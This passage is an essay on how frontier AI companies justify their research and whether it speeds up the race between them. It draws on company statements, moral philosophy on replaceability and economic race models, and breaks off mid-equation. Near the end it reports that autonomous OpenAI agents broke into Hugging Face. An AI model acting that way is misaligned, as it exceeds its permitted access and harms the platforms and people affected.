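# How companies justify frontier AI research, and whether it speeds up the race between them

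## What AI companies say in defence of frontier research

Frontier research is work on AI systems at least as capable as the best that exist. Most of it now concerns large language models. In pre-training, the first and most computation-heavy stage of training, a model learns from enormous quantities of raw text. Later stages shape how it behaves. The American companies doing this work include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chinese developers are some months behind.

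Around 2019, several researchers who later founded Anthropic measured how models improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. They found the improvement regular enough to predict, and called the regularities scaling laws. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the computation used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. A company that spends heavily on computation can therefore expect a better model, and so can its rivals. This encourages a race, in which each company gains from getting ahead of the others and works faster because they do. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the document that offered its shares to the public, as claiming that its business will lose to rivals unless its AI systems come to build their own successors.

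In the same prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, the historian Margaret O'Mara said AI differs from earlier technology because the companies building it describe it as both world-changing and dangerous.

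Money is one explanation for why AI companies build frontier AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale in November 2026, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. But the companies also give other reasons, which deserve to be considered on their merits. These all concern the counterfactual effect of taking part, which is the difference between what happens if a company takes part and what would happen if it didn't.

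### The reasons in order of date

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. The founders' slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. That is a reason to want the technology, but it doesn't explain why any particular company should be the one to build it.

OpenAI's founders offered a defence of frontier research when they announced their non-profit in December 2015. OpenAI (2015) argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but that when it did, it would be important to have "a leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. The founders wanted AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording on the day of the announcement, but the copy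 now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

OpenAI's 2018 Charter says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. To be effective, OpenAI wrote, it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter did not explain why. In it, OpenAI also worried about a late race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing under certain conditions. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has described building AGI as only a means, saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark that Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* uses against the company. OpenAI (2025) still repeated the sentence about the cutting edge to California's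 attorney general when defending its change of corporate structure.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, gave a more detailed reason in *Core views*. Anthropic argued that safety research has to use frontier models, on four grounds:

1. Many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback that an AI system gives on the basis of written principles.
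3. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
4. If future large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce convincing evidence of it.

Anthropic argued that access through another company's public interface was not enough, because researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it need to have developed it themselves. It acknowledged that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but said that too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. As an example of how it had balanced these risks, the company said that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

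In notes entitled *Anthropic*, Matuschak found this unpersuasive. He objected that the document discusses neither the incentives that push founders, funders and staff to accelerate nor how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories. The second omission matters more for the race, and Anthropic's later statements partly address it. In December 2025 the forum user kouteiheika quoted a text in which Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. A month later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

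*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November 2026, gives the fullest account of how one company might change the others. Amodei calls this doctrine the race to the top, meaning that a company uses example and market pressure to induce its rivals to adopt safer practices. He describes three channels. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once a company publishes them; responsible practices attract talented people, so other companies have to match them; and published analyses of risk improve public oversight. His evidence is an anecdote about hiring. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice.

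Amodei also said explicitly that the doctrine does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Some observers read him differently. In The Week's press round-up, Jasmine Sun of The New York Times attributed to him the belief that survival depends on his company reaching superintelligence before less responsible competitors. Amodei concedes that although the doctrine works better for the company in the lead, "being ahead also accelerates the field".

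### Four claims in one defence

These statements contain four separate claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

One defence AI companies give is that others will build the systems anyway. If true, this limits the harm a company does by joining in, but it gives no positive reason to join.

Another argument is that safety research needs frontier models. Taken alone, this supports having access to those models but not leading the field, since a company a few months behind would still be studying systems very similar to the best ones. It is also not obvious that safety researchers need a company of their own. Amodei himself now wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" inside AI companies. If such access allowed deep research as well as testing, part of the 2023 argument would no longer hold.

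The companies also claim that a leader can shape norms and law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and with proposing mandatory third-party testing of powerful models. This is the company's account of its own influence. Rivals have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that pressure from regulators on all of them could explain the similarity just as well. Amodei also weakens the case for leading when he accepts in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind.

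The last claim is that a company at the frontier will have the skill, money and standing to help when a crisis comes. This claim gets the least attention in the published statements and is the hardest to test, because the crisis and its timing are unspecified.

### The two arguments written out

The inevitability argument is the claim that one company's taking part changes little because others would build the same systems anyway. In full:

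1. Other developers have the money, staff and knowledge to build systems as capable as the company's.
2. If the company stayed out, they would build those systems at about the same time.
3. The company's presence does not make them work appreciably faster.
4. Therefore the company's taking part changes little about when such systems arrive.

Defenders of this argument seldom state its third premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Suppose rivals would reach some dangerous capability in 24 months on their own, but in 20 months with one more competitor. That competitor would bring the capability forward by four months, even though someone else would have built it anyway.

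The companies' own statements count against this premise, including Amodei's concession about acceleration. In *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI took credit for "vibrant competition", saying it existed "in part due to our progress". Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that if Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to race to the top, it induces its rivals to do both. If example and market pressure can spread good practices between companies, they can probably spread haste too.

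The argument also applies to only one company at a time. Each company may truthfully say that the others would continue without it, but this does not show that they could not all slow down together. Unilateral restraint, in which one company slows or stops without any commitment from its rivals, therefore differs from a common rule, which limits the speed of every company in the race. A company can consistently believe that others would take its place if it stopped and still support a common rule. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he asks for legislation to slow it.

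The emergency argument is the claim that frontier research is justified because the company will be able to help in a crisis nobody can now foresee. It needs more premises:

1. A serious emergency may come whose nature nobody can now foresee.
2. Helping would take models, expertise, money or standing that only frontier companies have, and that nobody could acquire quickly enough once the emergency had begun.
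3. The company would have these things at the time, and would use them to help.
4. Others would not give the same help in its absence.
5. The expected good of that help exceeds the expected harm of the company's research, including any emergencies the research causes or hastens.
6. Therefore the company does more good than harm by doing frontier research now.

The companies mostly imply that being ready for the unforeseen is a reason to do frontier research. In 2015 OpenAI said it wanted a leading institution to be in place when human-level AI arrives. Anthropic plans for what it calls pessimistic scenarios, in which making AI safe proves essentially impossible. It says its role would then be to supply the evidence and "sound the alarm", and warns that the signs may be "sudden and hard to spot". In his November essay Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defence against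 AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Each of these passages contains part of the argument, but none gives readiness for the unforeseen as the reason to do frontier research.

An outsider came closer to arguing explicitly that frontier research makes laboratories better prepared for later safety work. In an early forum discussion of why AI companies race, when OpenAI was reportedly worth a little over $20 billion, he listed arguments he found credible for trying to advance AI. Some laboratories had shown by their governance and staffing that they cared about safety, he wrote, and advancing AI would give them far more expertise and money to spend on it later. People who did not take part might lack resources and influence when these were most needed. He offered this preparedness as one consideration among several and did not try to show that it outweighed the harm.

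### Why the two arguments are hard to hold together

Replaceability is the degree to which others would do the work that a person or company declines to do. The inevitability argument holds only if replaceability is high, while the emergency argument holds only if it is low. If several companies can build a given model, then on the face of it several can also use it in a crisis.

A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let *H* be the harm the company's research would do if nobody else could do that research, and *B* the expected good of its emergency help if nobody else could give it. Let *r* be the share of the research that others would do in its absence, and *q* the share of the help. The net effect of taking part is then

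(1 − *q*)*B* − (1 − *r*)*H*.

If having a frontier model is all that makes a company useful in an emergency, *q* and *r* will be about equal, and the expression becomes (1 − *r*)(*B* − *H*). High replaceability then shrinks the benefit and the harm by the same proportion, so it cannot turn a net harm into a net benefit. With invented values of 60 for *B*, 100 for *H* and 0.9 for both shares, the result is −4. If *q* is 0.3 instead, the result is +32. The whole case depends on this gap between the two shares, and a company that uses both arguments should explain why the gap exists.

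A company's help might be harder to replace than its contribution to the danger if rivals have equally good models but are less willing to help. The company's character would then be scarce, rather than its capability. Help might also add up in a way that arrival dates do not, since a second team searching for a fault can find what the first one missed. A technical lead is a weaker reason. A company three months ahead is hard to replace as a helper during those months, but it is equally hard to replace as the builder of any danger its new model brings. The lead also has to coincide with an emergency. If the hazard rate (the chance that an emergency starts in a given month, given that none has started yet) is 2%, one would start during a three-month lead about 6% of the time.

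### What evidence would bear on the premises

The gaps between companies are partial evidence of whether others could and would build the same systems at about the same time. In his November essay, Amodei put the leading American companies rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Short gaps fit the argument that these systems are inevitable, but they fit equally well with the view that companies speed each other up, which would also keep them close together. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how fast rivals moved before a new company entered, or after one held back. Models of races, experiments, arms races between states and research contests in other industries can show how strongly competitors respond to one another, though each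 is only an analogy for AI.

Records of real crises are useful for testing the emergency argument. They can show whether anyone foresaw the crisis, whether the help that mattered required frontier capability or something more ordinary, and whether those who helped had prepared beforehand or equipped themselves in the first weeks. The time it took for someone else to offer equivalent help directly measures how replaceable the original helpers were.

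The best evidence of a company's willingness to help is what it did when helping required sacrifice, because stated purposes are only loosely binding. Anthropic told investors that it "cannot assure" them it will achieve its purpose of developing AI for humanity's benefit, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). In its newest principles, which chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026, OpenAI reserves the right to change course, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*.

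The balance of good and harm is the hardest to observe, because frontier research causes some of the emergencies it might help with. In the summer of 2026, autonomous AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Tahiti Infos recalled in *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). A fair count of the emergencies that frontier research helps resolve has to weigh them against the ones it causes.

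## Whether it matters morally that others would do it anyway

Long before AI companies existed, philosophers debated whether it matters morally that someone else would do the same work. Their best-known example comes from Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George, a newly qualified chemist, has poor health, small children and no work. An older colleague offers to get him a post researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the post would go to a young chemist with no scruples, who would probably push the research along faster. The colleague made the offer partly because this other chemist alarms him.

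A utilitarian, who judges acts by the happiness they produce, will tell George to accept the job because his family gains and the weapons research slows down. Williams traced this answer to what he called negative responsibility, the doctrine that if only outcomes matter, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. An AI company reasons the same way when it says that a less careful developer would otherwise take its place.

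The comparison with George helps the company less than it seems to. George would take a job that already exists and do good by doing it badly. The founders of a frontier company create new jobs, and the company has to do its work well to stay at the frontier. Its benefit therefore has to come from how it uses its systems or influences its rivals.

### Integrity and complicity

Williams thought the utilitarian answer was wrong in George's case. He argued that people build their lives around commitments, and that George's opposition to these weapons may be one of them. In Williams's view, a morality that requires George to drop it whenever other people's plans change which action has the best consequences makes him a mere means of carrying out those plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of Williams's work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating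 people from their deepest values in this way. A utilitarian can reply that George is merely squeamish. Williams answered that George's discomfort expresses a judgement that the work is wrong, and that calling it squeamishness doesn't show the judgement is mistaken.

Williams was less firm about a second example. Jim, a botanist travelling in South America, meets a captain who is about to have twenty villagers shot. The captain will release nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, so he didn't think integrity always outweighs saving lives. AI companies would say that their situation is closer to Jim's, since they believe the survival of humanity may be at stake. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas a company founder can only forecast what rivals will do over several years. The villagers are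 also begging Jim to accept, while the people an AI company puts at risk have not asked it to go ahead.

Williams also argued that if Jim refuses, the killings are still the captain's doing. The captain would be lying if he said Jim's refusal left him no alternative. Similarly, a company that stops does not force its rivals to continue. The rivals are therefore to blame for what they do, but this gives little guidance on how to reduce the danger.

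A company that is complicit in what its rivals do shares responsibility for the systems they build. On one view in legal philosophy, an accomplice is someone who makes a difference through what others do. A frontier company does this when it publishes a technique that rivals copy, trains staff who later leave for other companies, or shows investors that the business is profitable.

In an online debate about Anthropic, one participant compared racing towards a technology that might cause extinction to murder, which is wrong even if somebody else is planning to kill the same person. His opponent replied that refusing to murder normally leaves the victim alive, whereas refusing to build dangerous AI may leave everyone in the same danger. They disagreed about whether the rule against killing still applies when obeying it saves nobody. The first participant made a better argument when he said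 that a general who assumes war is coming will never feel responsible for starting one, and that a developer who treats advanced AI as certain avoids feeling responsible in the same way.

### Whether refusing really makes no difference

Unlike Williams, Jonathan Glover defends judging acts by their consequences in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). But he argues that people far too easily use the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, since a hired killer could use it just as well as a weapons scientist.

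People usually reply by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, rejected this reply. A fair description of the act has to include its circumstances, so the question becomes what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally able person would otherwise take it. This leads to the same conclusion as the original argument. Leaving the circumstances out is worse, because the test could then require one state in a balance of terror to disarm alone, and its enemies might destroy it. AI companies give a similar reason against unilateral restraint.

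Glover had more success with small harms. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later, troubled by conscience, each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. Each plate holds a hundred beans, so the villagers again lose their whole lunch, though no bandit has taken enough from anyone to notice. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of the total, which he called the principle of divisibility. It doesn't apply in the same way to an election, where a surplus vote for the winner doesn't affect who wins.

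The speed of AI development is mostly a matter of degree, so a company that brings a dangerous capability forward by two weeks has made a difference, even if nobody could detect it. The argument that others would do it anyway therefore requires that others really would have done the same work just as soon. Showing that one company's share is small isn't enough.

Glover also listed the side effects of taking the job. The scientist gives up the chance to do something useful elsewhere. Refusing on principle can shift colleagues' opinions, which merely failing to get the job would not do. A weapons researcher who campaigns against weapons research will look like a hypocrite. Side effects like these can reinforce themselves in what Glover called spirals, as when a falling currency deters buyers and so falls further. A race can also grow this way if each new competitor gives the others a reason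 to hurry.

These effects are larger for prominent people. Glover contrasted an obscure scientist with Bertrand Russell, whose dissent would have drawn wide attention, and Williams thought George too obscure for his example to influence anyone. The founders of AI companies are closer to Russell in prominence. By building what they call dangerous, they signal to investors, students and governments that a responsible person can do so.

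Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, examines the same excuse in the arms trade, where politicians defend sales to oppressive regimes by saying that the victims are no worse off than if someone else had made the sale. He argues that this defence often fails even if only consequences matter, because a sale can do harm beyond what another seller would have caused. The legitimacy that a respected company lends to frontier research may be one such harm, since a reckless rival could not lend it.

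Glover criticized refusing merely to keep one's hands clean. He discussed a principle he took from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me, and objected that other people may suffer when someone puts their own purity first. This is a fair objection to someone who refuses to join despite agreeing that joining would make things better, but it doesn't apply to someone who refuses because they expect joining to make things worse.

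Glover also considered the worry that his view would do damage if it became popular, because most people reason crudely and favour themselves. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, describes the danger that people would rationalise terrible behaviour with bad arguments that it changes nothing. Glover replied that a person can consistently follow a morality in private without recommending it to others. AI companies can't use that reply, because they publish their justification and their rivals can adopt it.

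### Why replacement is usually partial

When one person declines a job, someone else usually takes it, but the replacement would otherwise have been doing something else. If the replacement comes from another AI company, that company then has a post to fill and may hire from a third. The chain ends when an employer leaves a post empty or hires someone from outside the field. The loss to the field depends on how often each happens.

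A standard model of a labour market gives a rough answer. Let *d* be the percentage by which employers cut hiring when wages rise by 1%, and *s* the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows. If one worker withdraws, total employment falls by

*d* / (*d* + *s*)

of a worker. If employers and workers respond equally strongly, the field loses half a worker. It loses nobody only if employers do not respond to wages at all, or if an unlimited supply of equally good people is waiting at the current wage. The model treats workers as interchangeable, so it probably understates the loss when a rare specialist leaves.

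A company is harder to replace than an employee. A new frontier company slows its rivals a little by taking some of their staff and money, though they can hire again. It speeds up the race by drawing in people who would not have worked for those rivals and capital that investors would have put into other industries. It also releases products, and the rivals respond by working faster. How much a new company shortens the race depends mainly on how strongly the others respond.

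Founders are probably less replaceable than their investors, because one investor's money is much like another's, while a small team with an unfashionable idea may have no equivalent elsewhere. One participant in the debate about Anthropic argued that small groups produced many research breakthroughs by following directions that were unpopular at the time. He thought the field would have taken a noticeably different course if such a group had retired instead.

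### When every careful party reasons alike

The inevitability argument applies to only one company at a time, so several companies that rely on it can do worse together than any of them intends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are four careful companies. If one leaves the field, the others absorb its staff and customers, and dangerous systems arrive one month later. If all four leave, those systems arrive twelve months later. Each company can correctly calculate that leaving alone would gain only a month, decide that this is not worth the sacrifice, and stay, even though leaving together would have delayed the systems by a year.

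Some decision theorists think a careful company deciding alone should take into account that other companies may reason the same way. Under functional decision theory, people should choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. A company that follows this theory would ask what happens if all similar companies reach the same conclusion.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety, discussed this objection in a public exchange about helping to finance Anthropic's first funding round. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and conceded that the criticism was fair under functional decision theory. He argued in his defence that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have financed Anthropic from the start. His giving also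 rises with his wealth, and it is needed most in scenarios where AI advances fastest, which is also when such investments pay best.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose work helped inspire that family of decision theories, had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, but he did not accept the argument from decision theory. He wrote that people differ so much in temperament, values and beliefs that hardly anyone's choice mirrors anyone else's in the way the argument requires. He declined because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans, take part in something he thought increased the risk, or gain a financial reason to think well of the company. Tallinn agreed that concern about signalling had made him hesitate, but said that a world in which he had declined did not seem obviously better.

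Tallinn is persuasive about the money, but his point about giving where it is most needed is weaker as a defence of this investment. Buying existing shares in a listed chip maker would also have paid off if AI advanced quickly, without giving a new laboratory its first capital.

Dai may well be right about decision theory, but the problem of the four companies doesn't depend on it. Companies read each other's statements, hire each other's staff and face the same investors, so a justification that works for one soon spreads to the rest by ordinary means. Leaving alone would still gain only a month's delay, so the problem doesn't show that any one company should leave. But it gives all four a strong reason to seek a common rule, or at least to say publicly on what terms they would slow down together. A company that relies on the inevitability argument without making a serious effort to do either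 is helping to make the argument's premise true.

### The emergency argument as an option

A company that does frontier research to be ready for an emergency gains an ability to help that it may never need. This is similar to a financial option, where the buyer pays now for the right to buy or sell something later at an agreed price, and may never use it. But the company's research does harm in the meantime, and most of the people who bear that harm never agreed to it.

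The purchase is worthwhile if

*p* × *u* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of an emergency, *u* is the chance that this company can and will help when no one else would, *L* is the harm its help would avert, and *C* is the harm added by taking part. This is the earlier formula for the net effect of taking part, with the benefit split into its parts.

Two cases with invented numbers show how the condition works. In both, an emergency would do 1,000 units of harm, and the company's help would avert 500 of them. The company's research raises the chance of an emergency from 19% to 20%, which adds 10 units of expected harm. The company has a 50% chance of being able and willing to help. In the first case, there is a 40% chance that nobody else would give the same help, so *u* is 20%. In the second, capable rivals reduce that chance to 10%, so *u* is 5%.

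| | Help is hard to replace | Help is easy to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an emergency (*p*) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that only this company helps (*u*) | 20% | 5% |
| Harm averted by its help (*L*) | 500 | 500 |
| Expected harm averted | 20 | 5 |
| Harm added by taking part (*C*) | 10 | 10 |
| Balance | +10 | −5 |

The result changes between positive and negative because of one number, which represents how rivals would behave in an event nobody has foreseen. A small error in estimating the risk matters just as much. If the research raised the chance of an emergency by slightly more than two percentage points, even the favourable case would turn negative.

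Passing this test is not enough, because there may be a better option. In the favourable case, the company's balance is +10. Suppose a standing team of outside researchers, with reserved computing power and agreed access to existing frontier models, could avert 12 units of expected harm while adding only 1. Its balance would be +11, making it the better choice. The company should get credit only for what it adds beyond what such a team could achieve.

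Uncertainty about the future normally makes options more valuable, which defenders of frontier research could cite in its favor, but which can also be a reason to wait. A company that holds back can still enter later, though at some disadvantage. Going ahead can't be fully reversed, because rivals keep what they have learned from the company's work.

### An argument that no event can refute

The emergency argument is compatible with almost anything that happens. If a year passes without an emergency, one may come the next year. If one comes and others deal with it, the company may be needed for the next. Even if the company's own research caused an emergency, the company could cite it as evidence that emergencies happen and that someone should be ready. The argument would also justify much other dangerous research, since any powerful technology might be useful in an unforeseen crisis.

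A company could make the argument testable by stating in advance what kinds of help it expects to give, why nobody else could give them, and what would persuade it to stop. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 has done something similar privately, writing down events that would be grounds for resigning, including a severe or wilful breach of the company's safety policy, and resolving not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Another forum participant later asked what could count as a breach if the company may rewrite the policy when it becomes too burdensome. That is a good objection, and it also applies to conditions a company sets for itself, since they don't restrain the company if it can change them at will.

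A former OpenAI safety researcher who resigned over the company's leadership proposed that anyone in an AI race should have an exit strategy, accurately track how close their rivals are, estimate how bad a rival's victory would be, and seriously try the alternatives to racing. He first suggested that benefits should be perhaps ten times the harms before anyone imposes large risks on others. After a critic replied that this would stop nearly every honest developer from acting, he dropped the ratio and proposed requiring about 95% confidence that the net effect is good, after allowing for bias. The companies' published statements fall far short of justifying that much confidence.

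Outside judges would help because the important quantities are matters of opinion. They would need to see unpublished evidence, own no shares in the company and be free to publish their disagreement. One suggestion in the same discussion was to ask how many disinterested people had studied a decision, how varied they were, and whether they broadly agreed with it.

### Self-interest and the unilateralist's curse

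The people who judge that a frontier company does more good than harm are often those who gain most from it. They receive salaries, shares and standing, and they work among colleagues who made the same choice. One commenter on a list of reasons for and against joining such a company wrote that the main reasons for joining were really money and status. This is a reason to trust insiders' estimates of *u* and *C* less than their technical findings, though it doesn't make their arguments false. Critics have interests too, since refusing to work for an AI company earns respect among people who distrust these companies.

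Honest judgement has a problem of its own. Suppose ten groups independently consider starting a frontier company, that doing so would in fact be harmful, and that each group has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone and is likely to be mistaken. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The chance that some party wrongly goes ahead is lower if the parties share evidence and so make the same errors, but the bias remains as long as their judgements differ. A founder who finds that most informed people declined to do the same thing should treat this as evidence against the plan.

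Defenders can answer that the race has already begun, so a new entrant no longer decides whether it happens. That is true, and it means the unilateralist's curse applies only to the harm the newcomer adds. But the curse applies again to each new step that a single company can take alone, such as releasing a more dangerous kind of system before anyone else does.

### The case for and against taking part

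The best case for running a frontier company is that it would be more careful than its rivals. In the debate about Anthropic, a defender imagined someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. The benefit is much smaller than that 15-point gap, because the careful company may not build AGI first. If it has a 20% chance of doing so, the overall risk falls from 30% to 27%. The company may also lower the risk when it loses, if the race to the top works.

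The strongest argument against founding the careful company is that the extra competition could make everyone hurry. If, using the same figures, this adds four percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to 31% and the founders have made things worse. The company must also stay careful for years under commercial pressure, while the acceleration begins immediately. The founders are therefore betting that their influence will outweigh an added risk that everyone else has to share.

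An individual can more easily justify joining an existing company to work on safety. The company will continue either way, and the researcher gets access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and colleagues who can quickly put findings to use. Critics answer that companies steer safety staff towards work that improves products, that junior employees seldom see the most sensitive information, and that people gradually adopt the views of those around them. They also point to good work that began elsewhere, such as AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. Redwood Research, an independent organisation, pioneered this work, and frontier companies later took it up.

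The case for joining is strongest where the research needs models that outsiders cannot use and the researcher is free to publish the results. An engineer who would mainly make the models more capable has to fall back on the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. But even in the simple labour-market model above, declining the job would usually reduce the labour going into the race by a fraction of one worker.

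## What mathematical models of races predict

Economists began to model research races in the 1970s, mostly to find out which kinds of industry innovate fastest. Their models bear on the third premise of the inevitability argument, that a company's presence does not make its rivals work appreciably faster. Models of AI races add the risk of disaster, so they can also show what happens when one competitor holds back.

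### One more firm in a patent race

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) describes identical firms competing for a reward that goes only to the first to succeed. Each firm invests at the start, and a larger investment gives it a higher hazard rate of success. Because the firms work independently, the hazard rate of the first success is the sum of their individual rates, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of that sum.

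Suppose three firms each have a hazard rate of 1/60 a month. Their combined rate is 1/20, so the first success comes after 20 months on average. A fourth such firm raises the total to 1/15 and shortens the average wait to 15 months. This assumes that the newcomer brings entirely new staff and money. If four fifths of its resources come from the other three, and hazard rates are proportional to resources, the total is 3.2/60 and the average wait is 18.75 months, so the newcomer brings the invention forward by 1.25 months instead of five.

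These figures leave out any change in how hard the other firms work. If a fourth firm joined with new resources, the date would stay at 20 months only if the other three cut their combined hazard rate by a third. In Loury's model, firms do cut back. Each firm pays at the start and recovers its money only by winning, so another rival makes a large investment less attractive. But under his assumptions they cut back too little to offset what the newcomer adds, and the invention still comes sooner.

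Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, showed that this result depends on how firms pay for research. In their version, each firm pays month by month and stops when somebody wins. Let *V* be the value of winning, *W* the value of still being in the race, and *h′* the increase in a firm's hazard rate from one more unit of spending. The firm raises its spending until

*h′* × (*V* − *W*) = 1.

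Extra rivals reduce *W* because a firm still in the race is more likely to lose. An immediate win is then worth more relative to staying in the race, so each firm spends more.

AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they commit money to data centres well in advance but pay salaries and electricity bills as they go. In the example with four firms, the wait would be about 16 months if the three original firms each worked 10% less hard, and about 14 months if they each worked 10% harder. The two models differ on whether the rivals' response reduces or increases the newcomer's effect, but in both the newcomer shortens the wait.

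The effect would be smaller if the firms' attempts were not independent. If four companies all try the same method and wait for the same chips, the first success will not come much sooner than it would with three. Patent-race models also assume that finishing early is good, since they include no harm that could follow a firm's success.

### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added a trade-off between winning and safety. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.

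The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second. Call this lead Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then expect to gain *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. The leader can therefore take precautions up to the point where these are equal:

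*s* = Δ / *e*.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1). With *μ* set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

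| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, *e* = 1 | Everybody knows every team's capability, *e* = 1 | Everybody knows every team's capability, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 61% |

Risk also falls when capability matters more than cutting corners. With three teams, full information and an enmity of 1, raising *μ* from 1 to 4 reduces the chance of disaster from 75% to 32%.

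Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams make disaster more likely. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take large risks. When *μ* is high, adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With *μ* at 10 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

Companies could reduce enmity by agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If companies value those donations as much as their own profits, pledging half the prize halves the effective enmity. With three teams, that would lower the risk from 75% to 53% in the table above.

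The model does not include calendar time, so it cannot show how much earlier an extra team makes AI arrive. Its teams also choose their safety levels only once, whereas real companies can watch their rivals and adjust their own safety levels.

### How fast companies race when they share the danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models both speed and risk during a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. An index of capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period.

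Computing power, *K*, doubles every six months. A company uses a share *x* of it for capability research, a share *s* for safety research and the rest for customers. Capability then grows at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*.

The term *φ*(*F*) represents the help that AI gives to AI research, which makes research ten times as productive by the end of the period. Gan sets *ε* to one half, so a company needs four times the computing power to double its pace. Meanwhile, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*. At any moment, the hazard rate of catastrophe is

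*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × exp(−*S*).

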